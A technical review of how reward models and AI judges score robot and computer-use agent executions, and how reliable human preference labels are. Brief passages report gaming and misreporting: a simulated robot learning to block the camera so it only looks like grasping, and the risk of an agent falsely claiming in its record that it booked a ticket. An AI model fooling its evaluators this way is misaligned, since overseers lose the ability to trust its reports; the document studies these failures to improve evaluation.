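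The percentages may understate what the models can do. Tian and colleagues ranked executions by adding up the scores from every frame, which can favour a slow attempt over a quick one. They also don't report how often a second person would have agreed with the first person's judgements, so the highest achievable figure for tool use is unknown and may be well below 100%. Neither problem explains why models kept rewarding a robot that had just hit a bowl.

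Tian and colleagues attribute the problem to a shortage of bad behaviour in the training data. To test this, they added examples of failures to GVL's prompt. Written descriptions of common failures made little difference. Descriptions with videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, but did little for the hardest ones. Pouring and tool use improved only when the examples also included a score for every frame, and then by about 10%.

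The researchers got those frame-by-frame scores by using GVL to score each pair of executions ten times and keeping a set of scores that agreed with the human evaluator's choice. This gave them detailed labels from one human comparison per pair, without anyone having to score individual frames.

The experiment tested one model without retraining it, and the failures came from the same tasks as the test. It shows that seeing how robots fail at a task helps a model judge that task, but not whether a large archive of failures would help with unfamiliar tasks. Robometer's improvement from 0.54 to 0.64 when its developers added failed executions is better evidence on that question.

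One objection is that reward models lack information rather than examples, since a camera can't record force or touch. Tian and colleagues reply that people judge these executions well without such signals. That is a good reply for the lid and the spilled nuts, which are visible on camera, but it is less convincing for RoboArena as a whole, because its evaluators run the trials on their own robots and may notice things the cameras miss.

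### Lost progress and missing views

RRM-Bench-1K, which Liang and colleagues published with their survey in November 2026, tests for the mistakes that elapsed-time labels would encourage. It contains 1,117 videos of learned policies attempting 52 tasks on five types of robot, and all the failures happened naturally. Annotators went through each video frame by frame and marked when the robot met a requirement, failed or undid earlier work. A program turned these events into a progress score that can go down as well as up.

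The team tested 27 judges: 19 specialised reward models, seven general-purpose VLMs and one other decision model. The judges did best at comparing finished executions. Among attempts at the same task, the one with the highest final score from GPT-6.1 Sol was the most complete at least three-quarters of the time, compared with less than half for a random choice. Full successes were about twice as common as usual among the tenth of executions that Robometer or RoboReward scored highest.

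General-purpose models have also overtaken specialised ones at ranking executions. Four of them did better than every specialised model. The best, GPT-6.1 Sol, had a Kendall's τ of 0.70, compared with 0.47 for Robometer and 0.31 for RoboReward 4B. In Lee and colleagues' tests, a small specialised model had beaten the best general-purpose VLMs of 2025.

Judging an execution in progress was much harder. The team compared each video at one-second intervals and checked whether the judge's score fell when the robot lost progress.

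| Judge | Share of real setbacks detected | Share of reported setbacks that were real |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, shown the whole video | 24% | 74% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, shown two moments at a time | 36% | 33% |
| VLAC-Cut | 27% | 28% |
| Robometer | 26% | 18% |
| RynnValue 4B | 51% | 15% |
| RoboReward 4B | 4% | 21% |

No judge did well on both measures. The test was partly unfair to RoboReward, because Lee and colleagues built it to grade finished executions and its five grades are too coarse to capture second-by-second changes. But Robometer missed about three-quarters of the setbacks, even though its developers promote it as a source of reward at every frame.

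General-purpose models were fairly good at detecting dropped objects but rarely detected misplaced ones. A drop looks like a mistake in any task, while a careful placement looks like progress unless it is checked against the instruction. Specialised models detected somewhat more of the wrong placements, but none detected more than half. Robometer detected more than half of a rarer kind of setback, in which the robot achieved something and then lost it.

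In one run, a robot putting books away knocked over the whole shelf after about 20 seconds. Of the nine judges whose scores the team plotted, five lowered their scores after the shelf fell. Two ended with higher scores than they had given before the fall.

The last test covered limited camera views. More than a third of the single views showed too little to judge the task fully, and nearly every judge did worse on them. When a view showed nothing relevant, most judges that compared two moments still reported progress, while the general-purpose models that processed whole videos kept their scores nearly constant. Constant scores are arguably the right response here, because none of the judges' interfaces allowed the answer "can't tell". For the same reason, the benchmark doesn't show whether a model would use that answer sensibly.

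More cameras partly solve the problem. With two extra views, the 4-billion-parameter version of Robo-Dopamine 2.0 detected 57% of setbacks, up from 52%, and a larger share of its reports were correct.

### Replacing the human judge

Replacing human judges with a reward model makes sense for sorting finished recordings. Choosing the best of ten attempts, or discarding the worst half of a dataset, requires only a roughly correct ranking. An occasional error does little harm, and a person would take far longer than the model.

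Training a policy on the scores is more demanding, because the policy can learn to repeat whatever the judge wrongly rewards. Most of the models in RRM-Bench-1K would barely penalize a robot for putting cups on the wrong shelf. The drawer experiment shows that a learned judge can nearly match a person on a simple task with a visible result, but there is no comparable evidence for pouring or tool use, where learned judges agree least with people.

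Larger models of the same design don't appear to solve this. Liang and colleagues found that the bigger version of a specialised reward model usually did about as well as the smaller one. This fits the view that the training data is at fault, since doubling the parameters adds no new examples of failure. General-purpose VLMs complicate that explanation, because they rank executions best without any known training as robot judges. Better general understanding of video may therefore make up for some of the missing examples. However, RRM-Bench-1K measures whether the robot met the task's requirements, while RoboArena's evaluators also cared how it did so. The newer VLMs' results don't show that they would detect a rough grip or a near miss.

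People can therefore sensibly focus on labelling the failures that the models get wrong. Tian and colleagues suggest that the most informative failures look like progress but violate what the person wanted, and that failures on which current models are uncertain may also be valuable. A reward model can help to find these failures, since training would reinforce any failed execution that it scores highly, but a person still has to recognise that the execution failed.

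## Reward models for agents that use computers

An agent that uses a computer leaves a fuller record than a robot does. The agent receives an instruction and a screenshot, then clicks, types or scrolls. The record contains every screenshot, the exact actions between them and usually the agent's written reasoning. For web pages, it can also include the accessibility tree, the text description of buttons and fields that screen readers use.

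Software is also easier to reset than a physical object such as a crumpled shirt. In *OS-Themis*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained agents on simulated Android phones that returned to a clean state before each task. When the agent stops, a script can often check the result by looking for a file, a setting or a database entry. OSWorld, a widely used benchmark of 369 desktop tasks, scores agents this way.

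Many of an agent's effects never appear on the page a judge sees. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) mentions agents that buy a warranty when the user wanted only the product. The last screenshot may not show the warranty, and a script that checks only for the product will miss it.

### Outcomes and steps

Suppose a user asks for a refundable ticket from Leeds to York on 14 May. The agent pays, and the last page shows "Booking confirmed" and "Refundable", but the date is on another page, which is linked from there.

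| Step | Did the action work? | Did it help? |
|---|---|---|
| Enter Leeds and York | Yes | Yes |
| Click 14 in a calendar that has opened on June | Yes, a date appears | No, it is the wrong month |
| Tick "refundable fares only" | Yes | Yes |
| Pay | Yes | No, it buys the wrong ticket |

An outcome reward model judges whether the task was done. In this example it was not, but a model given only the last page would probably mark it as done. A step-level reward model, also called a process reward model, rates each action and should give the calendar click a low score.

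Step scores matter because an outcome reward spreads blame evenly. Many computer-use systems train with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that runs several attempts at one task and compares their rewards:

advantage = (*R* − group average) / group standard deviation

Every action in an attempt gets the same advantage. If the other attempts booked the right ticket, training makes the agent less likely to repeat the calendar click, but also less likely to enter the correct cities. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the outcome term and adds a second one calculated from step scores.

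They point out that the next screen usually shows whether a click worked, while its value may become clear only later. Their system therefore has a VLM divide the execution into groups of actions with a common subgoal, such as choosing the date. The VLM scores each action in the context of its group, then scores the group's contribution to the whole task:

step score = action score × (ε + (1 − ε) × group score)

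If ε is 0.2, an action score of 0.8 stays at 0.8 in a group that scores 1 but falls to 0.16 in a group that scores 0. Shang and colleagues tested this method on *CUARewardBench* (2025), which contains human labels for key good and bad actions on a desktop. With this method, the VLM Qwen3.6-27B judged 81% of these actions correctly, compared with 67% and 71% with two standard prompts. Agents trained with the added step scores also succeeded more often on OSWorld tasks.

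Rosset and colleagues define "process" more broadly, as how well the agent carried out the parts of the task it could control. A model writes a list of criteria before it sees the execution, and the process score is the share of available points earned. If route, date, fare type and payment are worth two points each, the ticket scores 6 out of 8 for process and 0 for outcome. The agent loses points only for the date, although the same mistake also meant that it paid for the wrong ticket. If an agent did everything right until the site required a login it didn't have, it would get full marks for process but still fail on outcome.

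### How often judges agree with people

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 executions by four language-model agents on five web benchmarks. Experts labelled each execution for success, side effects and pointless repetition. When two experts labelled the same execution, they agreed about success 89% of the time.

None of the 12 model judges reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the executions that each judge labeled successful had failed. In one case, a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put it in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it.

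The benchmarks' own scripts made the opposite mistake, rejecting many successful attempts. Their precision was 84%, but their recall was only 56%. One script required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence containing it. Such errors can change which agent looks best. On WebArena, a benchmark of self-hosted websites, the scripts ranked an agent built on Qwen2.5-VL above one built on GPT-4o, but the experts ranked them the other way round.

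Side effects were much harder to judge than success. When a judge built on GPT-4o mini reported a side effect, the experts agreed only about 7% of the time.

The expert labels also depend on a definition of success. Rosset and colleagues re-examined 30 executions that the experts had called successful and counted eight as failures under their own guidelines.

Their own judge, the Universal Verifier, checks the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and looks for side effects in a separate pass. On two sets of web executions, 246 in total, it accepted 1% and 8% of the failures and rejected nearly a third of the successes in each set. On the set where at least two people had labelled each execution, it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other, which was only moderately.

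A better model alone doesn't produce this result. When Rosset and colleagues used the Universal Verifier's model, GPT-5.2, in an older judge called WebVoyager, the share of failures it accepted on the first set fell from 45% to 10%, but the share of successes it rejected rose from 24% to 44%.

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng et al., July 2026) is a broader test, covering 1,019 executions on websites, phones, Windows and Ubuntu. Three people labeled each execution, and senior reviewers settled disagreements. Of 27 VLM judges, Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate, at 89.7%, though stronger models have come out since. Its accuracy fell to 69.7% on 284 difficult cases, mostly ones that had divided the annotators. About 70% of these cases were failures, so a judge that called every execution a failure would have done equally well.

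The judges accepted failures three times as often as they rejected successes. The written record of the agent's actions and reasoning seems to be part of the reason. Removing it from the judge's input changed 23% of verdicts and lowered accuracy by 7 points, while changing the number of screenshots had little effect on accuracy. The record is therefore useful, but it also lets an agent mislead the judge, for example by falsely stating that it has booked a ticket for 14 May.

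Judging individual steps is harder still. In *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), annotators spent more than 5,000 hours producing 67,264 labels for the steps of 305 long desktop tasks, which contain 2,814 subgoals. The table compares the macro-F1 of the best model judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, with that of a second person who labelled the same steps independently. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall and gives "yes" and "no" answers equal weight.

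| Question about each step | Second person | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is the agent working on? | 98 | 97 |
| Has it completed the subgoal? | 98 | 94 |
| Is it making progress? | 94 | 75 |
| Is the subgoal possible at all? | 92 | 62 |

The model was nearly as good as a person at recognising finished subgoals but much worse at recognising progress, which a step-level reward model has to do. It is sometimes unclear whether a step made progress, since an agent may add a useful feature to a program and introduce a bug in the same step. But people still agreed with each other far more often than the model agreed with them.

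### Similar: five scores for every step

Miao and colleagues avoided collecting human step labels by exploiting the ease of resetting software. Miao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Virtual Agent Learning and Reasoning*, introduced a reward model called Similar, which predicts five scores for each action:

- **Helpfulness:** how much the action contributes to finishing the task.
- **Odds of success:** the share of simulated continuations that succeed.
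- **Efficiency:** how much the action shortens the remaining work.
- **Task relevance:** whether the action relates to the instruction.
- **Coherence:** whether it follows sensibly from the previous action.

The first three scores come from running the agent several times from the same point and checking the results against the benchmark's correct answer. If three of four runs that start from the right date end in the right booking, the chance of success is 0.75, and if only one of four runs recovers from the wrong date, it is 0.25. GPT-4o supplied the last two scores as yes-or-no judgements.

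Miao and colleagues trained a VLM to predict all five scores, then used the Bradley–Terry loss to train a small network that weights the scores for each task. The training set contained 78,000 automatically labelled pairs of actions. People had written the benchmarks' tasks and success checks, and experts checked a sample of the pairs, but the training scores came from simulation and GPT-4o.

Similar then chose between actions that GPT-4o had recorded, and an open agent called OS-Atlas trained on those choices with direct preference optimisation. These are its success rates on tasks held out from the reward model's training:

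| Source of preferences | AndroidWorld (phone tasks) | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 30.4% | 20.2% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, used as it was | 31.3% | 22.4% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, trained on the same data by reinforcement learning | 33.6% | 27.0% |
| Similar, built on Llama 3.2 Vision | 34.9% | 37.3% |

The gain on WebArena is large, and it can't come simply from copying a better agent, because GPT-4o succeeded only 12.7% of the time there. The gain on AndroidWorld is much smaller. The reward model, Similar, chose the better of two actions only 61% of the time on its developers' own test, so the preferences it supplied were probably quite noisy.

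Training on human step labels can also work. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) reports that GUI-Shepherd, another step-level model, learned from human annotations and raised success on AndroidWorld by 7.7 points.

### SeekJudge: a learned reward against scripts

*SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared rewards from a reward model with rewards from a script by training the same agents on the same tasks with each. Similar's experiments didn't include this comparison.

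SeekJudge is a 9-billion-parameter model used in four roles. Two turn the execution into a text timeline of what each click hit and what changed on the screen. A third uses the timeline to write questions about individual screenshots, and the fourth answers them. For the ticket, one question might be which month the calendar was showing. This avoids giving the model dozens of images at once, which Wan and colleagues found made judges less accurate even when the decisive image was among them.

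The model produces seven scores for the whole execution, which a small regression model combines into one, and puts each step into one of nine classes, each with a fixed score. The reward is

*R* = execution score + 2 × average step score

A person scored about 20 executions, and the researchers used the scores to refine the judging instructions. People also wrote the task descriptions and decided how much each class of step was worth. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash then judged about 10,000 executions, and SeekJudge learned to imitate their judgments.

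Wan and colleagues trained two agents on OSWorld tasks involving the Chrome browser, presentation software and the operating system. On new tasks, UI-TARS-1.5-7B succeeded 28.0% of the time after training with SeekJudge, a learned reward, and 22.9% after training with scripts. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the figures were 31.6% and 30.2%, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Scripts measured success in every case, so even by that measure the learned reward did at least as well as scripts.

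On the training tasks, the scripted reward did better, with 56% against 49% for Qwen3-VL-8B. This suggests that agents trained on scripts learned more behavior specific to those tasks. However, each area had only 12 to 24 training and test tasks, so the result may not hold for a larger and more varied set.

Part of SeekJudge's advantage may come from giving partial credit. In the presentation tasks, adding step scores to its graded execution score raised success on new tasks from 34% to 39%. But a version that gave only a yes or no still reached 36%, compared with 30% for scripts, so partial credit can't explain all of the advantage.

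### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, used a much simpler judge, a VLM that sees only the instruction and the last screenshot. They measured its error rates on a separate set of labelled executions and adjusted the reward:

corrected reward = (verdict − *f*) / (1 − *f* − *m*)

The corrected reward is (verdict − *f*) / (1 − *f* − *m*), where the verdict is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", *f* is the share of failures the judge accepts, and *m* is the share of successes it misses. If *f* is 0.2 and *m* is 0.1, a "yes" earns a reward of 1.14 and a "no" earns −0.29. Over many executions, the average reward approaches the true success rate.

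Success on OSWorld rose from 28% to 43%. Across three operating systems, agents trained on the corrected reward did 5 points better on average than agents trained on the raw verdicts. The reason for this gain is less clear, because the correction only shifts and stretches the reward, so the agent that the judge accepts most often scores highest under both versions. The corrected reward is negative for failures, which may help the learning algorithm.

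The correction also depends on the judge making mistakes at the same rate whatever the agent does. A judge that never sees the ticket's date will accept a ticket for the wrong month every time, and adjusting the average cannot fix that.

### Choosing between scripts and learned judges

Scripts are preferable when success leaves an exact record in software that the researchers control. They take few resources to run and rarely mark a failed attempt as successful. They can also give partial credit. *OpenComputer* (2026), which covers 33 desktop applications, reports the fraction of checks that an agent passes.

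*CUA-Gym* (2026) describes a way to automate writing the scripts that check an agent's work. One model builds the starting state and a correctly finished state, while another writes the check from the task description alone. They revise their work until the check can tell the two states apart. This reduces the labour, but the resulting check can still reject a valid solution that neither model considered.

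Learned judges are more useful than scripts for open-ended requests and for live websites, where the right answer may change from week to week. They can also judge old recordings when there is no longer a machine to inspect. When a script and a judge disagree, the script isn't necessarily right. Wan and colleagues had people re-check 71 executions on which scripts and an AI judge gave opposite verdicts. The people, who saw neither verdict, agreed with the judge more often than with the scripts.

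Cost limits the choice of judge. Sun and colleagues estimate that a modest training run needs 51,200 judgements, which would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8 and about $68 with their 9-billion-parameter judge, OS-Shepherd. They trained OS-Shepherd on executions on which several strong VLMs agreed, without new human labels. It reached 86% accuracy on the full benchmark and 60% on the difficult cases.

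A judge can also inspect the computer itself instead of relying on screenshots. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, the judge runs read-only checks on the machine after the agent has finished, which raised its accuracy on a corrected version of OSWorld from 84.7% to 92.9%. In the ticket example, a judge able to act after the booking could open the link and read the date.

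## How reliable human judgements are

Researchers usually measure a learned judge by how often it agrees with people, and many reward models also learn from people's labels. Mistakes in the labels therefore affect both the training and the test. A human judgement is reliable if it matches what the agent did and what the person wants, and if the person would give it again. Four things can go wrong:

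| Problem | Example | Effect of collecting more judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | A rater means to press the left button and presses the right | Slips tend to cancel |
| Inconsistency over time | A rater accepts a crooked fold in the morning and rejects it after lunch | The changes cancel if they are haphazard |
| Disagreement between people | One rater wants speed, another wants quiet | The average is a mixture that may suit neither |
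| Shared error | The camera angle fools everybody in the same way | None |

Random errors tend to average out over many judgements because they have no consistent direction, but systematic errors do not, because they are in the same direction each time. Slips are mostly random and shared errors are systematic, while inconsistency and disagreement can be either.

### What random errors do to the scores

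Suppose careful raters would prefer execution A to execution B 95% of the time, but one answer in ten flips at random. A then wins whenever an answer for A survives or an answer for B flips:

0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86

More generally, if a share ε of answers flips, a true preference *p* appears as

*p*′ = ½ + (1 − 2ε)(*p* − ½)

When the fraction of flipped answers, ε, is below 0.5, every preference moves towards 50% but those above 50% stay above it, so the reward model can still learn the right order. At ε = 0.5 the answers carry no information. Above 0.5 the order reverses. For example, if 60% of answers are flipped, a 95% preference appears as 41%.

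An agent may still behave wrongly when its reward model ranks outcomes correctly, because flipped preference labels shrink large gaps in utility more than small ones. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 95% preference corresponds to a utility gap of 2.94, but flipping 10% of the labels reduces the apparent gap to 1.82. For a 60% preference, the same flip rate reduces the gap only from 0.41 to 0.32.

Suppose people prefer a fast delivery of a cup to a careful one 60% of the time, and a careful delivery to one that breaks the cup 95% of the time. If hurrying breaks the cup 14% of the time, its average utility is 0.06 lower than that of being careful. With the utilities learned from the noisy labels, it is 0.02 higher, so the agent learns to hurry. This happens because noise shrinks the learned differences in utility. Christiano and colleagues counteract the shrinkage by allowing for random answers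 in their reward model, but this works only if the designer guesses the error rate about right. They assume that one answer in ten is random, which amounts to 5% of labels being flipped, because a random answer is right half the time.

Noise also means that a researcher needs more labels to measure a close preference as precisely as noise-free labels would. If each label is flipped with probability ε, the number needed grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is 1.6 at a 10% flip rate, 2.8 at 20% and 25 at 40%.

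One way to reduce random error is to take a vote. If three raters each err 20% of the time, independently of one another, the majority is wrong when at least two of them err:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

Taking a majority vote of three raters on each pair halves the error rate but triples the work. By the formula above, the majority label for one pair is worth 0.63 of a perfect label, while single labels on three different pairs are worth 0.36 each, or 1.08 in total. When recordings are easy to collect, it is usually better to train on more pairs with one label each, much as the playhouse team did with 1.2 raters per episode. Repeated labels are more useful for test sets, where each answer has to be right, and for measuring how much people disagree.

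### How often people get it wrong

Christiano and colleagues compared their human judges with a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. On the simulated robots, the human labels ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient. Randomly flipping about 15% of labels would halve efficiency by the formula above. On most of the Atari games, the human labels did about as well as the program's or slightly worse, and often did about as well as 40% fewer labels from the program. Labelling errors are one possible reason for the shortfall. Contractors may also have judged by different standards, and they worked at uneven speeds, which concentrated labels in some stages of training.

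Human labels that depart from the programmed reward are not always mistaken, and in two cases they worked better. Contractors training a four-legged robot called Ant were told to prefer clips in which it was "standing upright", and the robot learned more from their labels than from the program's. In the driving game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. Their agent beat one trained by the same kind of algorithm on the game's own score, because that agent rarely overtook a car by chance.

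Agreement between raters gives another estimate of how often they err. Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, cite a disagreement rate of about 25% and error rates of 5–38%, drawn largely from work on language models. If two people err independently at the same rate *e*, they disagree 2*e*(1 − *e*) of the time, so 25% disagreement implies that each errs about 15% of the time. By the same formula, the experts who agreed on 89% of web executions would each err about 6% of the time. The real rate is higher if people share some of their errors, and lower if some of the disagreement is a matter of taste.

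Figures on the reliability of human judgements are scarce for videos of robots. The closest evidence comes from the playhouse team, which re-examined 100 judgements that a human player had failed and found 41 of them wrong. The team didn't re-examine judgements of success, so the raters' overall error rate was probably much lower.

People also contradict themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched two collections of chatbot and safety ratings for pairs of very similar items rated by the same person. The two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of the pairs in one collection and 36% in the other. One annotator scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. These rates may not carry over to robot videos, which usually give people more to have an opinion about than a greeting does.

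Ghafouri and colleagues argue that such inconsistency does not necessarily cancel out when ratings are averaged. The less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as 13 points less harmful on average than the other half, and removing the most inconsistent people changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale could explain part of this, because someone who answers haphazardly between 0 and 100 averages about 50, which is too low for a prompt that deserves a 90.

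### Simulating a flawed judge

Nobody knows the true error rate in a set of human labels, which makes it hard to study what errors do. *B-Pref* (2021) therefore replaced the human with a program that knows the true reward and makes errors of a chosen kind. Its simulated teachers can:

- choose at random, with probabilities from a model like Bradley–Terry's
- flip a fixed share of their answers
- favour the end of a clip, by multiplying the reward at step *t* of an *H*-step clip by γ^(*H* − *t*)
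- skip a pair when neither clip earns much reward
- answer "equal" when the two totals differ by less than a set amount, as *RIME* (2024) explains

A teacher that discounts earlier steps with γ = 0.9 gives a step ten before the end only 35% as much weight as the last step, so it would penalise a robot only slightly for knocking over a glass early in the clip. More labels from the same teacher would reinforce this systematic error, though they can correct errors from random choices and flipped labels.

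Rajaram and colleagues' summary of earlier experiments says that an agent can degrade significantly when 10% of the labels are wrong. They found a smaller effect in their own experiments, where they took real human comparisons for six simulated tasks, four involving walking or hopping and two in a kitchen, and flipped some of the labels. The table gives the resulting policies' average score across the six tasks. Policies trained on the true reward averaged 76.

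| Method | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 77 | 77 | 67 | 61 |
| Same model, dropping suspect labels | 75 | 74 | 71 | 64 |
| SARA, Rajaram and colleagues' method | 78 | 78 | 78 | 71 |

For the standard model, flipping 10% of the judgements made no difference to the average score, and flipping 20% lowered it by ten points. Scores varied widely between runs, and the first column still contains whatever mistakes the human raters made.

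These tasks probably also understate the damage wrong labels do. On one walking task, flipping 20% of the labels cut the correlation between the standard model's rewards and the true rewards from 0.50 to 0.11, but the policy's score only fell from 110 to 109. With 40% of the labels flipped, the correlation was slightly negative and the policy still scored 94. The policies learned from a fixed set of recordings, and an algorithm that stays close to good recordings can do well even with a poor reward. To avoid this problem, Yang, Hsu and colleagues ran most of the tests in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) on other tasks.

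The simulated teachers also leave out some of the problems with human judgements. They all use the same true reward, so they don't represent people who want different things from the agent. They also read that reward directly, so optical illusions can't mislead them as they can mislead people.

### Wrong labels or a different standard?

Yang and colleagues also checked human comparisons of a simulated robot hand that has to turn a pen to match a target orientation. People's answers contradicted the programmed reward 60% of the time in one dataset and 55% in another. The researchers call these labels "exceptionally noisy".

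Carelessness alone is a poor explanation for the 60%, because someone who answered at random would contradict the reward only about half the time. Luck could be part of it. Rajaram and colleagues say such preference datasets contain 100 to 500 pairs. With 100 pairs, random answers would produce at least 60 contradictions about 3% of the time, but with 500 pairs they would almost never produce a rate that high.

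The raters may instead have judged by something other than total reward. Suppose that in one clip the pen starts in the right position and slowly drifts out of it, and in another the hand turns a badly placed pen most of the way to the target. The first clip could easily have the higher total reward, because the pen spends more time near the target, but many people would prefer the second. Knox and colleagues found this kind of mismatch with summed reward in their delivery game. If the raters judged this way, their answers would be consistent and useful, and the programmed reward would be the wrong standard for checking them.

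The policies' scores don't show whether the human labels contained real information. Yang and colleagues' method scored 70 and 89 on the two pen datasets. Its performance on a simulated four-legged robot dropped as the share of artificially flipped labels approached 50%, so the good pen scores might reflect informative labels. However, on the pen tasks the method also trained the policy to imitate the recordings, which could have produced good scores even with useless labels. Rajaram and colleagues likewise found that different methods scored about the same on the robot-hand tasks. Showing the same people the same pairs again would be more informative. If they repeated their answers, they would be using some standard, and the researchers could ask what it was.

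### Errors that everyone makes

The standard example of a shared error comes from OpenAI's announcement of its 2017 work on learning from human comparisons. People were training a simulated robot to grasp an object. The robot instead learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping in the flat image people saw.

A hundred raters watching that video could all agree and still be wrong. More labels would only make the reward model more confident that the hand was in the right place, and checking whether raters agreed would not reveal the error. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. A second camera could have done the same.

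People also can't judge what images don't show. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for large joint forces from the usual rewards for their simulated robots, because a person watching a video cannot see those forces. This made the experiment fair, but a real robot would need a sensor to measure the forces, because viewers could not supply the missing penalty.

Instructions can also lead raters to make the same errors. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) describes a study of television violence that used detailed definitions to get its raters to agree. The raters agreed closely, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done.

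### Removing or outweighing bad labels

Many remedies start from the labels to which the reward model gives a low probability. The method in the second row of the earlier table leaves out up to 30% of the comparisons at each training step, choosing those with the largest loss. *RIME* does something similar while the agent is still training, with a threshold that changes over time.

In Rajaram and colleagues' experiments, dropping suspect labels gained about four points when 20% of the labels were flipped and three when 40% were. With 10% or fewer flipped, it lost between one and four points. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but the losses have a plausible explanation. A correct label on an unusual failure also disagrees with the model's prediction, so the filter may discard the examples that are most useful for training. The filter also doesn't help with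 the false grasp, because once the model has learned the mistake everybody makes, its predictions agree with the mistaken labels.

SARA (Similarity as Reward Alignment) relies less on each individual comparison. It puts all the winning clips in one group and all the losing clips in another. A network then learns a summary of what the winners have in common, and the agent's reward is the similarity between its behaviour and that summary. A few mislabelled clips make little difference to a large group. SARA held up best against flipped labels, but it discards which clip beat which, so a mediocre clip that beat a terrible one counts as a winner. When no labels had been flipped and the recordings included many expert ones, the standard reward model scored 90 on one hopping task and SARA scored 80.

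### Learning whom to trust

If the system records who gave each answer, it can estimate how reliable each person is. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, add one number per rater to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(rater *k* prefers A) = σ(α*ₖ* · (*u*(A) − *u*(B)))

A rater with a large positive α usually chooses the execution with the higher utility, while a rater with α near zero is guessing. A rater with a negative α consistently chooses the worse execution, perhaps because they misread the instructions or mixed up the buttons. Training adjusts the utilities and the α values together.

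A consistently wrong rater is more useful than a random one because the system can reverse their answers. Hosseini and colleagues showed this on a simulated walking task with 500 comparisons. The agent scored 263 with two reliable raters and three random ones, and 533 when they replaced one random rater with a consistently wrong one.

They also trained a simulated robot arm to sweep an object into a hole, using three reliable raters and one inverted rater, who each judged different pairs. The agent trained with the new method succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for one trained on the true reward. *RIME* had roughly half the new method's success rate, and a standard method that treated all raters as equally reliable hardly learned. This was a hard test for *RIME* because its filter was built for scattered mistakes. When the fourth rater answered at random instead, every method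 learned the task and the differences were smaller.

Reversing the sign of every utility and every α in the formula leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the data alone can't show which raters are inverted. Hosseini and colleagues resolve this by initially giving all raters equal trust and all behaviour equal scores, so that the larger group of raters determines the direction of the learned reward. In a simpler simulation with ten raters, the method found the right direction about 99% of the time when reliable raters outnumbered inverted ones, but it learned the opposite of the intended reward when inverted raters were in the majority.

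All of these raters were programs. Real people are unlikely to be wrong about everything, and a single number can't describe someone who judges speed well and neatness badly. Relying on the majority is also risky when most raters make the same mistake. If three of four raters were fooled by the false grasp, the method could learn to distrust or reverse the fourth rater's correct answers.

### Better questions and practice

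It is often easier to prevent errors than to model them. With an "equal" button, people don't have to guess between two clips that look alike. Christiano and colleagues found that, in the Atari games, the reward model still learned a good deal from their simulated judge's ties as long as they weren't too common. If a rater presses a "can't tell" button, the system excludes the pair instead of recording a tie. This helps when raters know that their view is blocked, but the people who judged the false grasp thought they could see, so they would have had no reason to press it.

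Kraus and Kroll recommend practice rounds with feedback, short sessions and a small pilot study in which researchers look into each disagreement. They also advise against reporting simple percentage agreement. Suppose a robot succeeds 90% of the time and two raters each say "success" for a random 90% of videos without watching any. They will agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

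κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two real raters agreed on 90% of those videos, kappa would be only 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. Correcting for chance agreement matters more as agents improve, because nearly all the labels become "success" and raters agree more often by chance.

There is less evidence about how much practice and screening improve reliability. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistency persisted among people who had passed attention checks, and that demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of it. Screening out a few careless people would therefore not have eliminated the inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

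### When disagreement is worth keeping

Kraus and Kroll distinguish labelling tasks by how far the answer depends on the person giving it. If two people count how often the name "Susan" appears in a document and get different totals, at least one has made a mistake. If they disagree about whether a remark is sexist, both may have answered carefully, and a majority vote would throw away information about what people think. Robot tasks vary in the same way. Whether a cup is on the table has one right answer, but people can reasonably disagree about whether a robot should offer help before anyone asks.

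The usual loss for training reward models gives the same result whether people disagree or all share a slight preference. If 60% of people always want the robot to speak and 40% always want it to stay quiet, the model learns a reward gap of 0.41 between speaking and staying quiet. It would learn the same gap if everyone slightly preferred speech and chose it 60% of the time. An agent trained on that reward will speak every time, which is reasonable if everyone slightly prefers speech but bad for the 40% who always want quiet.

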